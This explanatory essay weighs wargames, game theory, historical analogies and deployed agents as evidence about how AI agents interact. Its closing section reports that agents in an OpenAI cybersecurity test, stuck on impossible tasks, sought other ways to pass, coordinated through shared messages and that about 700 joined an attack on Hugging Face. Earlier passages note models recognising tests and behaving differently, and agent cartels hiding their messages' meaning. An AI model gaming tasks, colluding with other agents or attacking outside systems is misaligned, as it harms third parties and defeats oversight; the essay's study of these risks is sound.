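Panda and Reddie distinguish games that train their players from games that help analysts answer a question. A training game can succeed even if nothing like its scenario ever happens. Officials who have had to decide within an hour, in a game, whether to believe a report of stolen AI models may ask better questions when a real report arrives.

Wargames are valuable to analysts mainly because opponents think of things the planners did not. In a 2002 American military exercise, the retired general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy side. He sent orders by motorcycle courier to avoid electronic surveillance and sank sixteen US ships with missiles and small boats. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do. The exercise had exposed a weakness they had not planned for, and their reaction shows how easily organisers can steer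 a game back to the result they expected.

The best-known claim about the predictive power of wargames comes from Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the Second World War. He later said that officers had played out the war against Japan in so many ways beforehand that only the kamikaze attacks came as a surprise. If true, this shows that the games covered a wide range of possibilities, but not that the most common events in the games were the most likely in the war. Games that anticipated nothing also rarely become famous, so the well-known cases are not a representative sample.

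The frequency of an outcome in a wargame is also conditional on the crisis that starts the game. Suppose nuclear use would follow in 95 per cent of crises like Payne's. If such a crisis had a 1 per cent chance of occurring in the next decade, the risk over that decade would be just under 1 per cent. If the crisis were certain, the risk would be 95 per cent. The game provides no evidence of how likely the crisis is. Its designers had good reason to start with a dangerous one, since players learn little from a game in which nothing goes wrong.

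Rivera and colleagues cite a 2022 article by Erik Lin-Greenberg and others to support using wargames to study rare events in international relations. Such studies are more defensible when they examine how and why players decide. Panda and Reddie stress the discussion after the game, in which players explain which reports they ignored and how their team talked itself into a decision.

Researchers can also run the same game many times and change one condition. For example, they might give half of the groups a hotline to the enemy and find nuclear use in 5 of 20 games with it and 12 of 20 without. The difference would be evidence that hotlines help, provided that the artificial setting distorts both sets of games in about the same way, though neither figure would be a forecast. Intelligence Rising took four years to run slightly more than 40 games, while language models might play 40 in a day.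 That speed is the main advantage of Payne's approach, but only if researchers use it to vary the design as well as to collect more games.

### When a person plays an AI

If a model's choices are poor evidence about presidents, as Panda and Reddie argue, then a person's choices are also poor evidence about an AI system. The person brings human fears and loyalties to the role, and probably ideas from science fiction. The AI's goals are usually unknown in the situations that matter, so someone has to invent them. A player who decides that the AI seeks power will produce a different story from one who decides that it tries to be helpful, and neither story is evidence about the goals a real system will have.

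Speed is difficult to represent in a game played in rounds. If every player gets one move per round, an AI moves at the same pace as a cabinet, even if it could act a thousand times while the cabinet arranges a meeting. Designers can give the AI extra moves, but this soon exhausts the person playing it. They can also declare that the AI has completed a year of research in a week, which replaces the AI's decisions with the designers' assumptions.

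If a wargame includes an AI that copies itself, its designers need some way to represent how well the copies work together. If one person plays all the copies, they coordinate perfectly. If a team plays them, the players will misunderstand one another in human ways, which may not be how copies fail. Copies with the same goal can still fail to coordinate, as when the two copies of GPT-3.5 that had learned different driving rules blocked the ambulance. A game could test both perfect and imperfect coordination by having one person play all the copies in one run and several people who cannot talk freely play them in another.

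An AI that reasons better than people is the hardest role to play, because no player can produce a plan that is beyond human ability. The player can say that the AI hacks a power grid or persuades a general, but the facilitator must judge whether it would succeed. The AI will therefore look weak or unstoppable depending on whether the facilitator is sceptical or worried about AI. Several facilitators could judge the same move separately, and wide disagreement between them would show that the outcome depends on the facilitator's opinion.

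Using a language model for the AI's role and people for the other roles would avoid some of these problems. The model could respond quickly, run as several copies, and make choices that no human player would think of. But it would still be a present-day model standing in for a more capable one, and it would probably recognise that it was in a game.

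## Formal models of ideal agents

Formal models let a theorist study highly capable AI agents without using people or machines as stand-ins. The model specifies what the agents want, know and can do, and the theorist works out what they would choose if they made no mistakes. In noughts and crosses, for example, the rules are enough to predict that two perfect players will draw, while predicting a game between beginners also requires knowing which mistakes they tend to make. If future AI agents are far more competent than today's, a model of ideal agents may describe them better than experiments with current ones do.

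In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) claim only that certain things will be true of any AI agents that are rational, not that AI agents will be rational. They consider assuming rationality worth exploring because programs already act rationally in some settings, such as Go and poker.

### A bargain that beats fighting

Both sides lose something by fighting a war, so two rational sides should prefer some settlement to a fight. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked what stops them from reaching one. In his model, sides A and B dispute something worth 1 in total, and the winner of a war takes all of it. Suppose A would win with probability 0.6 and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. A prefers any share above 0.5 to war, and B prefers any share above 0.3, which leaves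 A less than 0.7. Both sides are therefore better off with any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 than with war.

If *p* is A's chance of winning and *c*A and *c*B are the two sides' costs of fighting, this bargaining range runs from *p* − *c*A to *p* + *c*B. Its width is the sum of those costs, so a more destructive war leaves more settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. The "war" could also be a lawsuit, a price war or a cyberattack between two companies' agents.

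The result assumes that there is a true probability that A would win, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that the sides can divide the prize as finely as they like.

### Why ideal agents might still fight

One reason is private information. Suppose A makes a single demand, which B must either accept or fight. A does not know B's cost of fighting, which is 0.3 with probability 60 per cent and 0.1 otherwise. B would accept a demand of 0.7 in either case. B would accept a demand of 0.9 only if its cost is high, and would otherwise fight a war worth 0.5 to A. Demanding 0.9 therefore brings A an average of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74, which is more than 0.7. If A is rational, it demands 0.9 and runs a 40 per cent risk of war.

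Asking B about its costs would not help, because B would claim low costs to get a smaller demand. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's leaders had expected "some blustering in St. Petersburg" and gave such warnings little weight. Fearon explains that a signal is informative only if a less determined side would hesitate to send it. Mobilising troops meets this condition but can itself make war more likely.

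Private information can also make the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose A puts its own chance of winning at 0.8, B puts A's chance at 0.5, and fighting would cost each side 0.1. A then wants at least 0.7, and B will concede at most 0.6. No settlement satisfies both when A's estimate exceeds B's by more than the combined cost of fighting, which is 0.2 here.

AI agents might reduce this problem if a neutral program could inspect B's records and report only B's cost of fighting. If that cost were low, B would welcome the inspection, so a refusal would suggest that it is high. But some information loses its value when revealed. An agent that plans to attack through a software flaw cannot prove the flaw exists without helping the other side repair it. New agents with no record of past disputes could also more easily disagree about which is stronger.

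Commitment problems are the second reason. Suppose A's chance of winning will rise to 0.9 next year. Both sides would prefer a permanent split of 0.6 for A to a war now. But next year a war would be worth 0.8 to A, so A would break the agreement and leave B with 0.2 at most. Fighting now is worth 0.3 to B, so B does better to attack now unless A can concede enough this year to make up the difference.

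AI could make this worse, because one upgrade might shift the balance of power between two groups of agents within days. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that both problems, especially commitment problems, raise the risk of a pre-emptive war between states before advanced AI arrives. AI could also help if A handed the decision to a program that would keep the promise and that A could not alter, but today's owners can usually rewrite their agents' instructions at any time.

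Fearon finds the third possible reason, indivisible stakes, the least convincing. Two princes cannot each have half of the Spanish throne, but their backers could in principle trade other things or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem, and the numbers above illustrate why. Before the draw, a lottery that gives A the whole prize with probability 0.6 is better than war for both sides. But if A loses the draw, it has nothing, while a war would still be worth 0.5 to it. AI agents may be good at finding trades and designing lotteries, but they would still need a way to make the loser accept the result.

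### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) showed how readable code can solve a commitment problem. Each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before it acts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that GPT-4 played, each player gets 8 points for mutual cooperation and 5 for mutual defection. If only one player defects, the defector gets 10 and the other player gets 0. Suppose both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Both programs then cooperate, and each player gets 8. If one player submits a different program instead, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 5. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, called a program equilibrium, even though the game lasts only one round.

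A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is fragile. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that two slightly different versions of such a program would defect against each other. An alternative program cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate, however the other's code is written. Such proofs may be impossible when the other program is a large neural network.

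A third kind of program simulates the other and copies what it does. If both programs work this way, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. Oesterheld solved this in 2019 by having the program cooperate without running the simulation in a small share of cases. If that share is 5 per cent, a chain of simulations ends after 19 on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each one above copies it. An opponent that always defects gets 10 points in 5 per cent of games and 5 in the rest, an average of 5.25, which is less than it would have got by cooperating.

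With three players, each simulation starts almost two more on average, and the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how deep the simulations go. They also prove that without shared random numbers, simulation cannot sustain some of the outcomes that Tennenholtz's method can.

In the version that Kovarik and colleagues study, the agents watch a simulation of themselves together before they choose. The simulated agents first watch a simulation too, and so on, with a small chance at each level that no further simulation starts. Only the real agents' choices affect the payoffs, but no agent can tell whether it is real. An agent gains by defecting if it is real, but if it is simulated, the agents one level up see the defection and can respond by defecting themselves.

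This is mathematically equivalent to a repeated game with an unknown end, in which the deepest simulation is the first round. With the payoffs above, cooperation can be an equilibrium if the chance of another simulation is above 40 per cent. A single simulation with no further simulation inside it would not work, because agents that had just watched it would know they were real.

The method fails if agents can recognise a simulation, an objection that Kovarik and colleagues themselves discuss. Current models already distinguish many tests from real use. An agent with that skill could cooperate in simulations and defect otherwise.

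### Language models in transparent games

Earlier attempts to have ordinary programs play games in which they could read one another's code went badly. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, describes a 2013 tournament in which the top three programs ignored their opponents' code and played at random. Language models are better at reading code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88 per cent of the time with the comments and class names removed, and 84 per cent with all the names scrambled. The test is limited because an agent deciding whether to cooperate needs to know how the program will treat that agent, rather than a partner that always cooperates.

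They also had copies of Kimi K2, an openly available model, write programs that the other copies could read, and revise them over ten rounds of submissions. Some copies were told to avoid exploiting others, some to deceive where useful, and some simply to maximise their score. The researchers then calculated which type would spread if successful types were adopted more often. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mixture. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, the score-maximisers always won. After the first submissions, the programs relied less on reading code and more on the history of play. Each Prisoner's Dilemma lasted ten rounds, so ordinary reciprocity could explain the cooperation, and the experiment does not test Tennenholtz's one-round result.

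Glass used strategies written in plain language instead of code. In pairs, nine strategies took turns deciding whether to share a sum equally or keep all of it, and Claude Opus 4.6 read both strategies and applied the decider's. The winning strategy shared only with strategies that would share with it. Unconditional sharing came eighth and unconditional selfishness last. Receiving a share was worth about five times what the sharer gave up, which favoured strategies that others were written to reward. Claude was also a neutral judge that carried out every strategy faithfully, whereas an agent with its own interests might publish one strategy and follow another.

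*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of making cooperation rational. Six models, instructed to maximise their own points, played four social dilemmas. In the table, 0 per cent is the payoff when everybody defects and 100 per cent is the payoff when everybody cooperates.

| Addition to the one-round game | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Repetition with the same partner | 59% |
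| New partners, with a record of their past choices | 32% |
| The same, with a record of their partners' choices too | 23% |
| A mediator that players can let choose for them | 70% |
| Contracts with payments that depend on actions | 80% |

The mediator resembles a program equilibrium because it follows a published plan that depends on who else has delegated to it. Tewolde and colleagues prove that all these additions make full cooperation possible in equilibrium, so such large differences could not be predicted from the theory. When they simulated users switching to more successful models, payoffs with repetition, mediators and contracts rose to about 99 or 100 per cent. They could not run this simulation for the two reputation systems.

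### Too many equilibria

Agents may not reach cooperation even if it is an equilibrium. By the folk theorem, a repeated game with sufficiently patient players has an equilibrium for any feasible average payoffs that give each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a player can always secure 5 points a round by defecting. Suppose one player always cooperates and the other defects in 35 per cent of rounds. The cooperator averages 5.2 points and the other player 8.7. This can be an equilibrium, because the cooperator would get only 5 points a round if it defected and the other player responded by defecting for ever. Mutual cooperation and constant mutual defection are also equilibria. Watching the agents for longer may not show which equilibrium they are playing. Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of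 Repeated Games*, showed that in an infinitely repeated game, almost any behaviour over a finite stretch is compatible with equilibrium.

Transparency does not remove this difficulty. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for programs. Kovarik and colleagues proved one for joint simulation, and suggest that agents would agree to it only if it left all of them better off than before. That condition would exclude constant defection but still allow the split of 5.2 and 8.7. Even two programs that each cooperate only if the other does could consistently both cooperate or both defect, and in Glass's tournament the judge chose cooperation.

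Fearon's model has a similar gap, since it does not determine which split between 0.5 and 0.7 the sides will choose. Suppose A's owner commits its agent to refusing any share below 0.65, while B's owner commits its agent to conceding no more than 0.55. The agents will fight, although both owners would have preferred 0.6 to war. The ability to make binding commitments solves one of Fearon's problems, but it can create another if both sides commit before agreeing on what is fair.

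### Assumptions and what remains useful

Real agents may also be neither ideal nor consistent. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated far less when a description of them was formatted as a bulleted list, which no theory of rational choice would predict. In *CoopEval*, GPT-4o sometimes worked out that one action was best whatever the others did, then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". In theory, cooperation becomes easier to sustain when another round is more likely. But raising that likelihood hardly changed how much the models cooperated with a fixed partner, and it made them cooperate less with changing partners.

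The models' conclusions also depend on their assumptions. An agent whose owner rewards it only for winning the whole prize would reject every split in Fearon's example and take its 60 per cent chance. *The Causes of War*, a set of lecture notes, adds the costs of peace to Fearon's three reasons for war. If staying armed costs each side 0.15, peace leaves 0.7 to divide and war leaves 0.8, so no split can satisfy both. Without that cost, the model would imply that a peaceful bargain always exists.

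Defenders of theory can reply that it still rules out some outcomes. Standard theory predicts that ideal agents will defect in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma without readable code, contracts or similar mechanisms. The newer models in *CoopEval* almost always defected, while GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time. This fits the idea that more capable agents behave more as the theory predicts, at least when instructed to maximise their own points.

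Experimenters can also use theory to decide what to measure. In studies of bargaining agents, they should record how much fighting reduces each side's payoff, what each side knows, how fast relative power changes and whether either side can make binding commitments. They could then deduct 0.1 from each agent's payoff if the agents fight, and gradually widen the gap between their estimates of who would win. Ideal agents that stick to their estimates must fight once the gap exceeds 0.2. Fights at smaller gaps would point to another cause, such as bluffing, and settlements at larger ones would suggest that the agents had changed each other's minds or valued peace for its own sake.

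## Historical analogies

Historical analogies start from a past event, such as a war or a market crash, rather than from assumptions about what agents want and know, as formal models do. Researchers then ask whether AI agents in a similar position would end up the same way. The evidence comes from decisions by people who could lose their money, their country or their lives, which neither a model nor a wargame can offer. But those people were not AI agents, and the actors in the best-known cases are whole states or firms.

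### From a past case to a prediction

Drawing an analogy takes four steps. The analyst picks a past case, matches its features to those of the new case, and predicts the same outcome. The last step is to check whether the cause of that outcome is also present in the new case, which is the hardest step and the easiest to skip.

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May wrote *Thinking in Time* (1986) to make officials more careful with historical analogies. *The use of history for business decision makers* (2011) summarises their method as listing how a past case resembles the present, how it differs, and what follows from both lists, then repeating this with several other cases.

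In 1976, a soldier at an American army base died of a swine flu virus that resembled the one thought to have caused the 1918 pandemic. The government feared a repeat and vaccinated more than 40 million people, but no pandemic came. Shortform's *Thinking in Time Summary* attributes the mistake to an attractive parallel that hid crucial differences. One difference was that the virus had not spread beyond the base.

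An analogy can still be a good place to start. Carroll and Sørensen, who developed a procedure for testing analogies between companies, told Stanford that insight usually comes first and that people then use logic to test whether it is correct. On this view, researchers can start with a hunch that AI agents will behave like nuclear powers, as long as they then test it.

### Three lessons for Vietnam

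In 1965, President Lyndon Johnson's advisers thought of three past cases as they debated sending combat troops to South Vietnam. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France had let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and he soon took more. In Korea, from 1950, American troops had saved the South, but China joined the war when the Americans advanced too far north. At Dien Bien Phu in 1954, Vietnamese forces had beaten the French. Munich and Korea were arguments for intervening, Korea was also an argument for escalating gradually, and Dien Bien Phu was an argument for staying out.

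*Analogies at War* (Khong, 1992) argues that leaders use historical analogies to think, as well as to justify decisions they have already made. It lists six uses of an analogy: defining the situation, identifying the stakes, suggesting a response, predicting whether the response will work, judging whether it is right, and warning of dangers. An adviser who accepted the analogy between Vietnam and Korea therefore got six answers at once, including some on points where the two wars differed. In Korea, an army had invaded across a border that American troops could defend, whereas many of the enemy in South Vietnam were guerrillas who already lived there.

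*Analogies at War* traces such errors to ordinary psychology. People choose cases by surface similarity, hold on to them, and overlook contrary evidence. The president's circle heard the warning from Dien Bien Phu but gave it less weight than the other two cases. In *Making War, Thinking History*, Record considers the use of Munich in 1965 the worst misuse of history he examined.

Analogies between AI and nuclear weapons can mislead when they rely on similarities that did not cause the historical outcome. The data centres that train AI models and the plants that enrich uranium are both large, expensive and of interest to foreign spies, but these shared features don't explain why the Cold War never became a nuclear war.

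### Nuclear deterrence and AI sabotage

The usual explanation is mutual assured destruction (MAD). Each superpower could absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker, so neither had reason to strike first. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed an equivalent, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), for superintelligence, or AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. As Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr summarise it in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), if one state made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They could secretly degrade a model's training or physically attack the computers.

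Much of the criticism concerns the fourth step, checking whether the cause of nuclear peace is also present in the AI case. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, notes that MAD has a clear red line, a nuclear attack, and that crossing it is highly likely to bring a devastating response. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* adds that MAIM relies mainly on prevention rather than retaliation, so each side has to observe the other's progress.

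The larger the penalty for a failed bid for dominance, the less likely failure has to be to deter a state from trying. Suppose the state gains *G* if its bid succeeds and loses *L* if it fails. If rivals stop the bid with probability *q*, the state is better off not trying when *q* is greater than *G*/(*G* + *L*). With *G* = 20 and a loss of 100 from nuclear retaliation, a 17 per cent chance of retaliation is enough to deter. If the state risks only an AI project worth 1, its rivals have to succeed more than 95 per cent of the time. Fear that sabotage might lead to war raises *L* and so strengthens deterrence, but only because the war might really happen.

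Rivals also have to recognise a bid for dominance. Suppose 1 in 20 large AI projects is such a bid, and spies flag 90 per cent of the real bids and 10 per cent of the harmless projects. Of 1,000 projects, they would flag 45 real bids and 95 harmless projects. If rivals attacked every flagged project, about two thirds of the attacks would hit harmless ones.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares MAIM with Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 call for an international moratorium that states would enforce by bombing a data centre if necessary. That plan assumes that states can detect dangerous progress and stop it in time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence a promising way to slow a race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most tasks, but doubts that it could halt progress for good. If projects became very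 resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, states could threaten them only with missiles, a dangerously unstable situation.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. They argue that states will probably threaten sabotage anyway, so it is sensible to combine those threats with stabilising measures. This is a reasonable defence of the policy, but it no longer depends much on the analogy with mutual assured destruction (MAD). Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 is arguably a closer parallel, since it was also an attack on an unfinished project. Some scholars think it drove Iraq to start a larger, secret programme. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* similarly notes that great powers facing such threats have sometimes started preventive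 wars.

Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* recommends the Cold War literature on stability and limited war to people who think about AI, as long as they read it with discernment. One of the first differences it raises between AI and the Cold War case is that rivals may not be able to see when a country crosses an important threshold in AI. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection that also covers the nuclear revolution, Sarah Kreps argues that faster AGI development could make relations between the powers more stable.

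All these arguments are about governments. Even if MAIM worked perfectly, it would show only that states can deter one another from building certain AI systems, not that AI agents would deter one another. Cold War leaders had bodies, families and cities to lose. An agent with copies in a dozen data centres could survive an attack on any one of them and retaliate from the rest, which favours stability. But it would also have less to fear from an attack, which could make threats useless against it. Deterrence would then work only if the agent cared about something else that an opponent could destroy, such as its owner's money.

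Readable code could also change the result. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a largely automatic system meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. An agent whose code others could inspect might make such a threat fully credible, but it would also remove the person who can doubt an alarm. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

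### July 1914

The First World War is the standard example of a crisis that escalated out of control. On 28 June 1914, a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austrian throne. Austria gave Serbia a 48-hour ultimatum on 23 July and declared war on 28 July. Russia mobilised its army to support Serbia, and Germany declared war on Russia and then on France. After German troops invaded Belgium, Britain entered the war on 4 August, 37 days after the assassination.

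Fearon uses the crisis to explain why rivals may not believe a sincere warning. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* discusses another explanation when it covers agents that cannot trust one another. On this hypothesis, Germany feared Russia's growing power, and Russia could not credibly promise not to use that power.

The outbreak of the First World War suggests that a group of AI agents may slide into a conflict that few of them wanted. Suppose five companies' agents had promised to support their partners in any dispute. If one agent blocked a competitor's payments, the competitor's partner might retaliate, and each promise could draw in another company. Military planning had a similar effect in 1914. Germany planned to defeat France before Russia was ready, so Russian mobilisation put Germany under immediate pressure to attack. When the Kaiser asked on 1 August whether the army could march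 only against Russia, his chief of staff replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men.

Historians disagree about what caused the First World War, which makes the fourth step difficult. Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that German leaders knowingly risked a major war to gain power in Europe. In *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), Christopher Clark spread the responsibility among several governments that did not see what they were bringing about. The war is a reason to worry about aggressive goals if Fischer is right, but about interlocking promises between agents that mean no harm if Clark is right.

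The speed of AI agents could make a crisis like that of July 1914 worse or better. They could go through the whole crisis before people had time to meet. People may also fail to use the little time they get. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an automated American missile-defence system shot down a British plane and killed both men on board. Its operators had one minute to override it, but they trusted the system. On the other hand, diplomats in 1914 could discuss only a few proposals a day, whereas agents might compare thousands of settlements before an ultimatum expired and could revise a mobilisation plan for a million men in seconds.

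Readable code could also help. Germany could not tell whether Russia was mobilising to attack or to pressure Austria, and an agent that could prove it would act only if attacked would remove that kind of doubt. But if an agent's code revealed a plan to strike first, others might strike even sooner.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The flash crash is the closest of the four analogies to interacting AI agents, because many of the actors were computer programs. Two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reported their investigation in *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account at length and adds an analysis of individual trades.

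The trouble began in the market for E-minis, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. A mutual fund company wanted to sell 75,000 of them, worth about $4.1 billion, and used a program that aimed to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

| Time in New York | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The program starts selling |
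| 2:41 to 2:45:27 | The E-mini falls by more than 5 per cent |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price steadies |
| 2:47:54 | Shares in the consulting firm Accenture trade at one cent |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to where it was before the drop |

The selling rule was based on the assumption that heavy trading meant plenty of buyers. But high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and resell within moments, were passing the same contracts back and forth. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that they traded over 27,000 contracts between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 but ended up holding only about 200 more. Under the 9 per cent rule, those trades alone would have led to about 2,400 further sales in the next minute, twelve times the number of contracts the traders had added to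 their holdings.

From 2:32 to 2:45, investors who wanted to reduce their holdings sold more than 80,000 contracts net, while those who wanted to add to theirs bought only about 50,000, according to the official account quoted in Mother Jones (2010). Short-term traders could not fill the gap. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these traders' combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts. Initial data from the SEC (2010) show that the S&P 500 fell as far as 8.6 per cent below the previous day's close and ended the day 3.3 per cent below it.

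People still disagree about how much high-frequency traders were to blame. *The Flash Crash*, a presentation of the same research, counted only 16 of them among 15,422 traders. They first appeared to the researchers to have made the fall worse, but the published study reports that they responded to price changes as they had on the three previous days, while the slower market makers changed their behaviour. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) wrote that there was "no one culprit" and mentioned bad economic news from Europe. In *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing*, Varma (2010) complained that the official report had impressive graphs but few convincing explanations.

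The finding that the high-frequency programs' behaviour did not change is a problem for anyone who wants to test agents in advance. A tester who had studied the programs from 3 to 5 May would have predicted their behaviour on 6 May quite accurately but would have had no warning of a crash. The danger came from the combination of these programs with a large seller and nervous traders.

The five-second pause worked partly because all E-mini trading takes place on one exchange, run by CME Group. The New York Stock Exchange also slowed trading in several falling shares, including Accenture, but CME Group reports that orders moved to other exchanges, where the prices kept falling. AI agents that deal with one another by email, contract and direct payment have no single exchange that could pause them all. Some of the harm they cause, such as leaking a secret, would also be impossible to reverse,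 whereas exchanges could cancel the one-cent trades afterwards.

The opposite lesson could also hold for more capable agents. The selling program ignored the price, whereas an agent built on a language model might notice that one cent is an absurd price for a share in a large company and ask its owner what to do. But thousands of copies of one model could all wrongly decide to sell at the same moment.

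### Firms as artificial agents

A company is also an artificial agent in some respects. It owns property, signs contracts, pursues profit and can outlive everyone who works for it. The science-fiction writer Charles Stross has called corporations slow AIs. Economists study how owners get managers to act in the owners' interest when no contract can cover every situation. In 2018, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield applied this work to the problem of giving an AI system the right goals.

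Firms seem to be an encouraging analogy for AI agents. Millions of them compete for the same customers, yet they almost never fight one another with weapons. When they disagree, they bargain or go to court. But they also form cartels, which suggests that AI agents will need something like competition law.

Peace between firms depends on the states around them. The English East India Company operated far from any government that could control it, and by the early 1800s it had conquered much of India with an army of about 250,000 soldiers. Courts and police are therefore a likely reason that firms behave well. AI agents would have the same reason to behave well only if somebody could identify them, take their assets or shut them down.

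The ease of copying AI agents further weakens the comparison. A firm that wants to double in size has to recruit and train people, which gives its rivals time to react, whereas a successful agent could multiply in an afternoon, given enough computers. Hammond and colleagues stress that developers can easily duplicate AI systems, which spreads the cost of training one over millions of instances.

Firms also consist of people, who can refuse an order, resign or talk to the police. In the 1990s, the FBI broke up a price-fixing cartel in lysine, an additive for animal feed, with the help of an executive who secretly recorded its meetings. He could go to prison, and he had a life outside the company. A cartel of AI agents would have no such member unless somebody designed one. It might leave better evidence, though, because investigators could read every message between the agents and run copies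 of them to see what they do. That advantage would disappear if the agents learned to hide what their messages meant.

### Few cases, chosen with hindsight

Anyone who argues from history can choose a case after seeing how it ended. People remember the crisis of July 1914 because it led to a world war. Many of the same powers were involved in crises over Morocco in 1905–06 and 1911, Bosnia in 1908–09, and the Balkan wars of 1912–13, none of which led to a general war. One general war in five crises is a rate of 20 per cent, but with so few cases the 95 per cent interval is about 0.5 to 72 per cent. Even that interval assumes the crises were independent, although governments that had backed down in one were less willing to do so in the next.

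The nuclear record provides just as little evidence. The United States and the Soviet Union both had nuclear weapons by 1949, and there has been no nuclear war in the 77 years since. That is compatible with an annual risk of almost 4 per cent, by the same reasoning that applies to failures that never appear in a test. People living after a nuclear war might also write less history, so the surviving record may look too reassuring.

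With enough cases to choose from, an analyst can support almost any conclusion. If each of ten past cases had an even chance of favouring a policy, and the cases were independent, there would be a 99.9 per cent chance that at least one favoured it. Someone who wants AI agents to carry out every threat can cite the 1938 Munich agreement, the usual argument for standing firm against a rival, while someone who wants them to back down can cite the outbreak of war in 1914, the usual argument for restraint.

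The political scientist Alexander George calls it dangerous to draw lessons from a single case, and cites Neustadt and May's warning against relying on one analogy. Using several cases helps only if the analyst chooses them before looking at the outcomes. For example, a researcher could take every crisis between great powers from 1900 to 1914, ask the same questions about each, and see how the last one differed from the others. The study would still cover only a few states in one part of the world.

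### Real stakes

The case for using history anyway is that no other source records how decision-makers behave when the stakes are real and extreme. Players in wargames and laboratory games have little or nothing to lose. In October 1962, John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev decided what to do about Soviet missiles in Cuba while believing that a mistake might kill millions of people, including their own families.

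A single crisis can also provide a lot of evidence. Historians can use recordings of Kennedy's meetings to trace which options his advisers raised, which they rejected and why. Khong used similar records to compare the options officials considered on Vietnam with the options that would have followed from each analogy. Such work can show how a mechanism operates, such as how a deadline narrows the choices people discuss, even when it cannot show how often the mechanism leads to war.

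This evidence is about people, so it applies most directly to the governments and companies that will own AI agents, instruct them and decide when to switch them off. How far it applies to the agents themselves depends on whether the mechanism requires a human. The pressure to strike before a rival grows stronger comes from the situation, so an agent could face it too. Exhaustion and fear for one's children apply less readily to agents, although a model trained on human writing may imitate their effects.

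Researchers can test some historical lessons on current agents. They could build a simulated market with one exchange, let agents start a crash, and check whether a five-second pause stops the fall. Then they could add a second exchange without a pause and see whether the selling moves there, as it did with Accenture's shares.

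## Evidence from AI agents already in use

Agents working on real computers can do whatever those computers allow, including things nobody planned for, whereas agents in a simulated town such as Emergence World can take only the actions its designers thought of. Studying agents already in use therefore lets researchers observe unscripted behaviour in a real environment, which most other proxies don't offer.

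Researchers have little control over the deployments they observe. They usually cannot run one again with a single instruction changed, and they rarely have a similar group for comparison, although Assad and colleagues could use petrol stations that had not adopted the pricing software. Incidents attract attention because something went wrong, so they are poor evidence of how often agents behave well.

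### The group behind the Hugging Face attack

The most detailed record of a large group of agents comes from the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July 2026. OpenAI had meant each of the tens of thousands of agents in its cybersecurity test to work alone. By one estimate, 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to pass, and on 8 July one of them left a message where others could find it.

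Within hours, more than 50 agents were writing to one another. By 13 July, about 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. These figures come from the report Wijk and colleagues published on 26 August. Two of its three authors work at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and the third works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

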